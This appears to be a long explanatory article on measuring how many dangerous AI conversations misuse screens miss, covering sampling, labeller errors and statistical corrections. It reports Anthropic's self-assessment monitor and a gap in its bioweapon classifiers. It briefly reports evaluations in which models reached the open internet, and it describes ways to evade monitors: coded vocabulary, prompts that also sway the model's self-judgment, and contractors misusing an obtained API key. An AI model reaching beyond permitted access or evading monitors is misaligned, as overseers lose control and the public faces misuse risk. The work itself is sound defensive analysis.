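For example, suppose lawyers find 10,000 relevant documents and leave 990,000 unreviewed. They sample 2,399 of the unreviewed documents and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. They would estimate that they missed about 9,900 relevant documents, for a recall of about 50%. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, a margin of error much smaller than 2 points, because the margin shrinks when relevant documents are rare. But that interval corresponds to between 6,300 and 14,700 missed documents, so recall could be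 anywhere from 40% to 61%.

The same test would be nearly useless in the running example. A sample of 2,399 conversations would contain no misses 95% of the time. That result would still be consistent with up to about 12,500 misses in total, so recall could be as low as 6%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied how far such estimates can go wrong. In one of his examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000 documents, of which 3,000 are relevant. The search has therefore found 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If lawyers sample 100 documents from each group, their estimates of recall average 31%. About one time in twenty, they find no relevant documents in the sample from the left-behind group and estimate a recall of 100%.

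Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to take a smaller sample, because a smaller sample is more likely to produce an apparently perfect result. In the running example, an audit of 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of finding no misses, and an audit of 1,000 has a 98% chance. A company that published only the estimated recall would therefore be more likely to report a perfect score if it audited fewer conversations.

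A confidence interval removes much of this incentive, because a smaller sample produces a wider interval. But the standard formula assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, and it often gives intervals that are too narrow. Webber recommends simulation instead. A computer generates many pairs of counts that are consistent with the sample, one for the relevant documents returned and one for those left behind. It then calculates recall for each pair and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For 10,000 conversations with no misses, this method gives a recall between about 24% and 100%.

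### Conversations that auditors can't read

An audit covers only the content that a company has kept and is allowed to read. Suppose the company in the running example doesn't store a fifth of its traffic, and half of the 200 misses are in that fifth. Even if it labelled every stored conversation perfectly, it would find only 100 misses. If it assumed that the unstored conversations had the same rate of misses, it would estimate 125 in total. That assumption could easily be wrong, because the people with most to hide may well choose the option that leaves no record.

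Meta's sampling also has gaps of this kind. It leaves out private messages and parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for less than 10% of views.

Some sampled items may also never get a label. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) discusses the case where reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos and don't finish the rest. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 high-scoring videos, 10% of them bad, and 9,000 low-scoring ones, 0.1% of them bad. The true rate of bad videos in the sample is 1.09%, but if reviewers label all the high-scoring videos and only half of the low-scoring ones, the rate among the labelled videos is 1.9%.

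The blog's remedy is to calculate the rate within each score band and weight each band by its real share of the traffic, which brings the estimate back to 1.09%. This works if the unlabelled videos in each band are similar to the labelled ones, which they wouldn't be if, for instance, uploaders had deleted the worst videos before reviewers got to them.

Privacy is a harder problem for AI services than for public platforms. To find one miss by random sampling in the running example, people would have to read about 50,000 private conversations. If they sampled only the top-scoring 1%, they would still read more than 600 for each miss. For child abuse material, OpenAI promises that its experts review only what a classifier flags. A company that makes this promise can't also have its experts review a random sample of unflagged uploads. With automated labelling, people would read fewer conversations,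 but someone would still have to check a sample of the labels.

### Rare classes inside a good average

A screen can have good overall recall and still miss every conversation about one kind of danger. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations in the running example concern biological weapons, and the screen misses all 10. Its overall recall could still be 80%, because these would be only 10 of its 200 misses.

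A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. To show by random sampling that there were no more than ten, the company would have to label about 3 million conversations without finding any. Stratified sampling would help only if the classifier scored these conversations higher than most, which it may not do if it misses all ten.

Some research on legal review suggests that this worry is exaggerated. *FOMO* (2021) estimates how often the relevant documents that lawyers missed would contain a topic absent from the ones they found. If they found 100,000 relevant documents and none mentioned a topic, the rule of three implies that the topic appears in at most about 3 in 100,000. At 80% recall, they would have missed another 25,000 relevant documents, and the chance that at least one of those mentioned a topic that rare would be about 53%. The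 paper multiplies this by the 5% chance that the limit is wrong and concludes that the missed documents would contain a new topic in about 2.6% of cases. At 60% recall, the figure is 4.3%. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) puts the figure below 5% even at 50% recall.

These calculations assume that a topic is as common among the missed documents as among the found ones. That may be reasonable for a lawsuit where many emails repeat the same facts, but it is a poor assumption when a classifier has never learned to recognise a certain kind of request, or when users are trying to avoid detection. For example, when Facebook had no classifiers for hateful posts in Hindi and Bengali, its hits in other languages couldn't have shown how common those posts were. A lawyer may also lose little by missing one more email on a familiar topic, but a single missed conversation about a biological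 weapon could matter more than all the other misses combined.

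## Labelling errors when dangerous content is rare

The calculations so far assume that labellers make no mistakes. In practice they do, and their mistakes distort the results most when dangerous content is rare.

Suppose the company in the running example has a labeller, either a person or a language model, check all 9,992,000 conversations that the screen let through. Of these, 200 are dangerous, or 2 in 100,000. The labeller marks 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones.

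| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,992 | 9,981,808 | 9,991,800 |
| Total | 10,172 | 9,981,828 | 9,992,000 |

The labeller marks about one conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, roughly 50 times the true rate, and 98% of the marks are false. If the company counted every mark as a miss, it would estimate its recall at 7% instead of 80%. Labelling a smaller sample wouldn't help, because 10,000 labels would include about ten false marks and usually no dangerous conversation.

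The 20 dangerous conversations the labeller overlooked have little effect on the estimate by comparison. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label images for Pinterest, point out that overlooked violations lower the estimate by a limited share (here 10%), while false marks can inflate it without limit, and inflate it more as violations become rarer. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to limit false marks.

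When dangerous content is more common, false marks and missed conversations can offset each other. This labeller would mark the right number of conversations if about 1% of them were dangerous. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. The model that checked the recommendations made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so its estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points. In the running example, the labeller makes 9,992 false marks and overlooks only 20 dangerous conversations, so its errors barely offset each other.

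### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the company knows how often its labeller makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the estimate. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the labeller's sensitivity, or recall (90% here), and its *specificity*, the share of harmless items it leaves unmarked (99.9%).

The marks consist of correct ones and false ones:

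marked share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (marked share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the labeller marks 0.1018% of the conversations. Subtracting the 0.1% it would mark by mistake leaves 0.0018%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.002%, or 200 misses.

A wrong figure for sensitivity has little effect on the estimate. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 80% when it was really 90%, it would estimate 225 misses. But if it assumed a specificity of 99.95% when it was really 99.9%, it would estimate about 5,750 misses, an error of about 28 times the true number. If it assumed 99.85%, it would estimate about −5,400. The correction subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size, so a small error in either can be much larger than the difference between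 them.

The company would normally measure specificity by having people label some conversations and counting how many harmless ones the labeller marked. With 1,000 harmless conversations, it would get one of these results:

| False marks in 1,000 | Chance | Estimated misses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% | 11,300 |
| 1 | 37% | 200 |
| 2 or more | 26% | −10,900 or lower |

These corrected estimates are typically off by about 11,000 misses, compared with about 10,000 without the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the epidemiologist Greiner showed in 2003 that the correction can do more harm than good.

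More labels would help, but people would have to label about 3.1 million harmless conversations just to bring the standard error from this source down to 200 misses. This figure is calculated with a formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If people labelled that many random conversations without mistakes, they would find about 62 real misses, enough to estimate the total directly with a standard error of 13%.

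Even a company that knew the specificity exactly would have some uncertainty about the number of misses. If false marks occur independently, their number varies by about 100 from month to month, which alone makes an estimate of 200 misses uncertain by about 110.

Researchers have run into these problems with much more common categories. In the study of recommendations, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier that had wrongly marked 3 of 94 test pairs of review items (3.2%) as similar. With so few errors, the real error rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, and it set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer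 than 3.2% of pairs as similar.

That rule would be risky for a company measuring misses. If the company estimated its labeller's rate of false marks at 0.102% when the true rate was 0.1%, it would report no misses and a recall of 100%.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 98% of the measured rate. The correction is most needed when the two rates are this close, but it is also least reliable then.

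### Having people review every mark

Removing the false marks is usually better than estimating how many there are. The company can have people review all 10,172 marked conversations and count only those they confirm. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will confirm 180, and the company will estimate its recall at 82%, close to the true 80%.

Reviewing only the marked conversations also saves a great deal of reading, because reviewers find one real miss in every 57 conversations, compared with one in 50,000 if they read at random. The company could run the labeller on a random million conversations and have people review the roughly 1,000 it marks. They would confirm about 18 misses, almost as many as the 20 they would find by reading the whole million.

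The review can't recover the 20 dangerous conversations that the labeller never marked. If the company knows that the labeller's sensitivity is 90%, it can divide the 180 confirmed misses by 0.9 to get the total of 200. If the sensitivity were 45% instead, reviewers would confirm only 90 misses, and without this adjustment the screen's estimated recall would rise to 90% only because the labeller had overlooked more dangerous conversations.

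Checking the sensitivity by sampling unmarked conversations is harder than the original audit. Only about one in 500,000 unmarked conversations is dangerous, a tenth of the rate in the original audit.

Reviewers may also wrongly confirm some of the false marks. If they did so for 1% of them, they would add 100 harmless conversations to the 180 dangerous ones. The actual error rate may be higher, because reviewers see the harmless conversations that most resemble dangerous ones. Dobi and colleagues report that their model's false positives are rarely innocuous and usually fall close to the policy's line.

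### Language models as labellers

Pinterest cut the cost of its labels by about 95% when it switched from people to language models. But models can differ considerably on the same material. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues compared several models and one trained reviewer against labels settled by experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the reviewer's, but it also wrongly flagged more harmless images. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points lower than the reviewer's, and it wrongly flagged fewer harmless images.

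A majority vote of three models had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. A test set like this may contain many difficult cases, so we expect fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic. But human labels also contain false positives, and a person who wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce as many false alarms as the labeller in the table.

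Much of the recent work on correcting model labels comes from a related field, where one language model judges whether another has answered well. Good and bad answers are both common there, and the corrections can work with few human labels. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, much worse than our labeller. When such a judge marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. In their simulations, corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while for most true values the uncorrected intervals almost never did.

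Even with common categories, the correction doesn't always reduce the amount of human labelling needed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For all seven, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected estimate was more precise.

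Lee and colleagues show that a labeller's error rates, measured once, can be reused when the share of correct answers changes, provided the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler shows that reusing them can fail badly when sensitivity and specificity change. He had a model, Mistral Large, judge biology answers from two other models, and summarised its accuracy with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In his case study, using the same correction for two models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

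A company comparing its misses from month to month faces the same risk. If a cyberattack in the news led more people to ask innocent questions about hacking, the labeller's false-mark rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. Using last month's correction, the company would estimate about 1,100 additional misses, even though the amount of dangerous content had not changed.

Fiedler sensibly recommends checking J before trusting a correction, since a low J identifies a poor labeller. The company in the running example would have passed this check, because its labeller has a J of 0.899, but dangerous conversations there are too rare even for a good labeller.

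### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on several real datasets in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and the interval calculated from machine predictions alone failed to contain the true value in every one.

The method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. The company has a model label all the let-through conversations, has people label a small random sample of them, and subtracts the model's average error in that sample:

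estimated rate = share the model marks overall − (share the model marks in the sample − share people mark in the sample)

Suppose people label a sample of 10,000 conversations and find none dangerous, but the model has marked ten of them as dangerous. Each false mark in the sample represents about 999 in the full set, so the company subtracts 9,992 from the model's 10,172 marks and estimates 180 misses. But the number of false marks in such a sample easily varies by three. The estimate would be about 3,200 misses with seven false marks and about −2,800 with thirteen.

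A tuned version gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that with any fixed weight, the estimate is correct on average even if the model is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. In the running example, the best weight is about 2%, so the company would almost completely ignore the model's labels.

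Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. Applied to the running example, they give the following numbers, assuming unlimited machine labels and people who make no mistakes:

| Method | Human labels for a standard error of 20% |
|---|---:|
| Human labels only | 1.25 million |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 77 million |
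| Basic prediction-powered inference | 63 million |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.23 million |

Two of these totals are several times the number of conversations on the service. Tuning fixes this but reduces the human work by less than 2%. If one conversation in ten were dangerous, even the basic version with the same labeller would need only about an eighth as many human labels as an audit without a model.

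A company can calculate this before paying for any labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this, and its formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's predictions carry no information. For very rare content, a language model therefore helps most by choosing which conversations people review, as in the two-stage method above.

### When experts disagree

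All of these methods treat some set of human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. But people will often disagree about dangerous content. One expert may see a detailed question about growing a pathogen as ordinary coursework, while another may see it as a step towards a weapon.

Suppose that, besides the 1,000 clearly dangerous conversations, there are 1,400 borderline ones, of which the screen flagged 400 and let 1,000 through. An expert who counts none of the borderline conversations as dangerous finds 800 hits and 200 misses, a recall of 80%. An expert who counts all of them finds 1,200 hits and 1,200 misses, a recall of 50%. Neither expert has misread a conversation, but they define "dangerous" differently, so labelling more conversations wouldn't bring the two figures together.

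Agreement rates can be high despite such differences when the content is rare. If two experts each mark 10 of 10,000 conversations as dangerous and have five in common, they agree on 99.9% of all the conversations but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked.

A majority vote reduces careless mistakes. In one policy area at Pinterest, the false-positive rate was 1.9 points lower with three reviewers voting than with a single reviewer. But a vote can't determine what a policy should prohibit, and publishing only the result hides how close the vote was. Pinterest sends images that repeatedly have a large effect on its estimates to specialists, who decide whether the model made a mistake, the policy was ambiguous or a new kind of threat has appeared. If the policy was ambiguous, the company needs to clarify it, then relabel older samples if it wants to compare them with new ones.

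Wei and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct. A company could therefore report recall measured against its own interpretation of its rules, and an outside expert could get a very different figure from the same conversations.

### Blind spots shared by the screen and the labeller

A company can detect expert disagreement by asking more than one expert, but it sees no disagreement when the classifier and the labeller share a blind spot. Suppose that 150 of the 200 misses use a coded vocabulary that neither recognises. If the labeller marks 45 of the other 50 as dangerous and reviewers confirm all 45, the company will estimate its recall at 95%, even if it labels every conversation on the service.

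Correcting for sensitivity doesn't help if the company measures it on the wrong conversations. The easiest dangerous conversations to test the labeller on are the 800 that the screen caught. The labeller might mark 90% of those, but it marks only 45 of the 200 misses (22.5%). Dividing 45 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 50 misses, so recall still appears to be 94%. The correction assumes that the labeller does equally well on all dangerous conversations, which is least likely to be true of the ones the screen missed.

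*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by authors at Meta, stresses that a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If a platform's automated system, second reviewers and auditors all misread a policy in the same way, the audit will find few errors and few appeals will succeed. Comparing audit results with appeal outcomes then "fails silently". Agarwal et al. suggest more varied evaluators, deliberately difficult test sets and fresh test data, but expect these to reduce shared blind spots rather than eliminate them.

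A labeller can also recognise a problem and have nowhere to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for their company's clients. The automatic quality check failed none of 100 test conversations, while people who read all of them confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here because there are no recorded failures to scale up.

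In a set of 220 conversations, the language model judging them had written 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. But its scoring form had no category for these problems, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check didn't use its scores anyway. This is a small study of one product, and the defects were common enough to find by reading 100 conversations. For a comparable check in the running example, people would have to read millions.

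When a model chooses which items people label, the human sample can miss the same cases the model misses. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With people labelling 2.5% of the transactions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time when the sample was random. When the selection favoured cases a model was unsure about, the intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method.

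Wu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of fraud was partly to blame, along with frauds that the model had confidently misclassified. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a less than 1% probability of being fraud, so the steered samples were less likely to include them. A sample without them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The dangerous conversations that a screen lets through are about 80 times rarer than these frauds, and the people who write them may be trying to look harmless.

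Human labellers can miss the same content as the model, even when the sample is random. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed people the model's verdict, and the study acknowledges that this would bias their answers towards it. Hiding the verdict removes that influence, but labellers still need to know what a disguised request looks like to flag one.

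## Second screens, re-scans and confirmed misses

In the running example, measuring the misses with a random sample takes a million labels or more, even with help from the classifier's scores. Most companies can get evidence more easily by running a second screen on the same conversations, searching old traffic again with a newer model, or counting the misses that other people have reported to them.

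### Comparing a screen with a stronger one

Since June 2026, Anthropic has run self-assessment, a monitor in which Claude judges each conversation after responding. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier serves as a *reference screen*, a better or more expensive screen whose flags are treated as correct.

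The 78% is *relative recall*, the share of conversations flagged by the reference screen that the tested screen also flags. It differs from recall because it leaves out every dangerous conversation that the reference screen missed.

Suppose a company in the running example tests its screen this way. The reference screen catches 700 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and flags nothing harmless, and the tested screen catches 546 of those 700, or 78%. The tested screen could have caught anywhere from none to all of the other 300, which the comparison doesn't cover. Its true recall is therefore anywhere from about 55% (546 of 1,000) to 85% (846 of 1,000).

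lowest possible recall = relative recall × reference recall

highest possible recall = lowest possible recall + (1 − reference recall)

| If the reference screen catches | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 74% | 79% |
| 70% | 55% | 85% |
| 40% | 31% | 91% |

Relative recall is nearly the same as recall if the reference screen is excellent, but it is little evidence of recall if the reference screen is poor. The company usually doesn't know which it has, because measuring the reference screen's recall poses the same problem as measuring the original screen's.

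The lower part of each range is usually more likely. If the tested screen did as well on the 300 conversations that the reference screen missed as on the other 700, it would catch 234 of them, and its true recall would also be 78%. But those 300 are probably harder to recognise, so we would expect it to catch fewer.

The figure also depends on which reference screen the company picks. A company that compared its classifier with an exact copy would find a relative recall of 100%. It would get the same result from a cascade such as Anthropic's, in which the stronger classifier runs only on what the first one has flagged. To learn anything about the first classifier's misses, the company has to run the stronger one on conversations that the first let through.

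Running the reference screen takes computing time instead of reviewers' time. If 700 in every 10 million conversations are dangerous, the screen would have to process about 1.4 million conversations to find 100 dangerous ones. Those 100 would be enough to measure a relative recall of 78% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Mistakes by the reference screen can also make the tested screen look worse than it is. If the reference screen flagged 700 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, a screen that flagged exactly the 700 dangerous ones would have a relative recall of 87.5%.

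The 94% for high-priority conversations is encouraging, since these are the ones Anthropic most needs to find. But that group would leave out any request for help with a weapon that the stronger classifier misclassified as coursework. If that classifier caught 70% of the truly urgent conversations, self-assessment's recall on all of them could be anywhere from 66% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 30% it caught.

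### Self-assessment and its blind spots

Performance could also be worse than the 78% average on the conversations that matter most. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a prompt clever enough to make Claude cooperate might also affect how Claude judges the conversation afterwards. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from the trick that worked on Claude. O'Shei therefore expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

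This is an argument rather than a test result. Anthropic could test it by calculating relative recall separately for requests that Claude refused and requests that it answered, because the monitor already records refusals. If O'Shei is right, the figure for answered requests should be lower. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade it.

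Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and that it has helped the company improve its other classifiers. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that self-assessment found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual exploitation linked to a single customer in August, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. The article also describes a test in which researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still recognised 90% of these threats.

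If Anthropic's other methods had missed the August incidents, the company would have had over 100,000 misses counting by incident but only one counting by customer. By either count, the discovery is better evidence of earlier misses than the 78%, because it concerns content that the other screens let through.

Such discoveries don't raise a screen's relative recall, and they can even be counted as errors. If a company treats the reference screen's results as the truth, a dangerous conversation that only the tested screen flags counts as a false positive. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 100,000 false positives a month. Even if the tested screen caught all 300 dangerous conversations that the reference screen missed, they would make up only 0.3% of these false positives, and reviewers would have to read about 330 flagged conversations to find each one.

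### Estimating the total from the overlap

Two screens can also provide an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

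For screens, the formula is:

estimated total = hits of screen A × hits of screen B ÷ hits they have in common

Suppose screen A finds 800 dangerous conversations, screen B finds 700, and 560 are on both lists. Screen A found 80% of screen B's hits, so if those hits are typical of all dangerous conversations, screen A also found about 80% of the total. The estimated total is 800 × 700 ÷ 560 = 1,000. Together the screens found 940 different conversations, which leaves an estimated 60 that both missed.

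The estimate is correct here because the two screens are *independent*, meaning that screen A is no more likely to catch a conversation that screen B caught than one that B missed. Real screens are rarely independent. Both usually catch the blatant requests and miss the well-disguised ones, so they share more hits than independent screens would.

The table shows what happens with different overlaps when there are really 1,000 dangerous conversations and the screens still find 800 and 700.

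| Hits in common | Found by at least one screen | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 680 | 820 | 824 | 4 | 180 |
| 560 | 940 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 520 | 980 | 1,077 | 97 | 20 |

An overlap of 680 means the two screens tend to catch the same conversations. The company would conclude that it had found almost everything, even though 180 conversations got past both screens. Relative recall would also overstate how much screen A catches. Screen A caught 680 of screen B's 700 hits, or 97%, but its true recall is 80%.

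The estimate is too high when the screens have different strengths, as in the last row, because they overlap little in what they catch. Some evidence suggests that AI classifiers can differ in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes *probes*, small models that take the answering model's internal calculations as input. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes seemed to pick up different signals from those that separate classifiers use, so combining the two can give stronger protection than using either alone. A probe is therefore a more useful second screen than another classifier of the same type, but this doesn't make the two independent, since a very well-disguised request could still get past both.

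Two screens can have too many hits in common even if neither influences the other. Suppose half of the 1,000 dangerous conversations are blatant and half are disguised, and each of two screens independently catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each screen finds 500 conversations, with 410 in common, so the estimated total is about 610. Together the screens found 590, so the company would think about 20 remained, when the true number is 410.

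Estimating the total for each group separately would fix this. For blatant conversations, 450 × 450 ÷ 405 gives 500, and for disguised ones, 50 × 50 ÷ 5 also gives 500. But the second estimate depends on only five shared hits, so chance could change it considerably. Three shared hits would give 833, and eight would give 312. The company would also have to sort its hits correctly by how well users had disguised them, and some conversations may be disguised so well that neither screen catches them.

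Reviewers have to confirm every hit before the company uses the formula. If they wrongly confirmed 40 harmless conversations from each list, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,110.

Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for a related problem. The method would use the overlap between the errors found by audits and those found by appeals to estimate how many posts a platform has wrongly removed. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to look wrong to an auditor and to be appealed. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

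That judgment may be too harsh for some uses of the method. If a company has good reason to think its screens share strengths, it can treat the estimate as a minimum. In the first row of the table, it could correctly say that there were at least 824 dangerous conversations, but that is only four more than the 820 it had already found.

A random audit solves the problem of shared strengths because conversations enter the second "catch" by chance. If the company correctly labelled a random tenth of its traffic, it would find about 100 dangerous conversations, of which the screen would have caught about 80. The formula would then give 800 × 100 ÷ 80 = 1,000. But the company would have to label a million conversations, which a second screen was supposed to make unnecessary.

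### The contractor chats that nobody screened

A company that has kept its old conversations can run the second screen months later. Anthropic did this in 2026 after discovering that it had not screened one of its channels for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic uses classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with this protection in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

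The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no flags reached anyone who could review them. The classifiers would have recorded no hits on these platforms whatever the contractors had written. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report in which it rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in that report, and it has since changed its assessment for February to low.

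Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged in a later report that many vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance in *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful answers.

To find out what happened, Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan everything people wrote on the platforms during this period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

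| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | none mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

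### What the clean result supports

The result is most convincing for the 62 transcripts with no obvious explanation, because staff read all of them. If staff judged them correctly, Sonnet 5 flagged no clear misuse in that group.

It is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in a random 30 is consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378. A person with bad intentions might also have chosen this work because it gave them a legitimate reason to ask for dangerous information. Their transcripts could look like their colleagues', so staff might need to know each contractor's assignment to spot a problem.

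Any conclusion about the transcripts Sonnet 5 did not flag depends on its recall, the share of dangerous transcripts it catches. The Next Web mentions no measurement of recall and no sample of unflagged transcripts. The table shows how many dangerous transcripts there would have to be for the scan to have at least a 95% chance of flagging one or more, assuming it had the same chance of catching each, independently of the others.

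| Recall of the scan | Dangerous transcripts needed |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |

Even a mediocre scan would therefore probably have flagged something if hundreds of contractors had been seeking help with weapons in different ways. The lack of flags is much weaker evidence that no single careful person was seeking such help. Someone who used the same coded vocabulary in 50 conversations could get past the scan every time, because its chances of catching each conversation wouldn't be independent.

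The scan also covered only the human side of each conversation. If someone split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, the answers might have revealed more than the questions did.

A random sample of the unflagged traffic would not have helped much, because it could have ruled out routine misuse but not a few serious cases. If staff had read 10,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, then by the rule of three, up to about 40,000 of the 133 million could still have involved misuse.

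The red-teaming records are a better check, at least for fairly direct requests. If Anthropic knows which contractors it asked to seek harmful biological information, it can count how many of their transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. For example, if there were 500 such transcripts and all 378 flagged transcripts were among them, the scan's recall on that kind of request would be 76%.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Its own monitoring hadn't exposed another incident on the same platforms, which it learned of only through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software direct access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers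 that block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Re-scans for events and for intentions

Anthropic also re-scanned old traffic for evaluations that had gone wrong. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

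A search like this may have higher recall than a search for weapon-seekers. A model that connects to an outside server usually leaves traces in the transcript, such as a command and the server's reply, while a person's bad intentions may leave none. Because the evaluations shared a partner, Anthropic could also examine that partner's other evaluations closely instead of relying on one scan of everything. Four is still only a minimum, since it counts only the evaluations that were found. Dividing it by the 481 million transcripts would not give a rate of misconduct, because one evaluation can produce many transcripts.

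Like sampling audits, re-scans work only on conversations that the company has kept and may search. Some of Anthropic's business customers don't let it keep their conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which helps these customers spot misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

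This is better than keeping nothing, since a pattern that develops over several days is hard to see if the company deletes the conversations. But Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives information such as the category of harm and the status of each case, while the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. Anthropic therefore depends on the customer to confirm its hits, and even an honest customer may be slow to report its own employees. To check for misses, the customer would have to read transcripts that the system had not flagged.

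### Confirmed misses as a limit on recall

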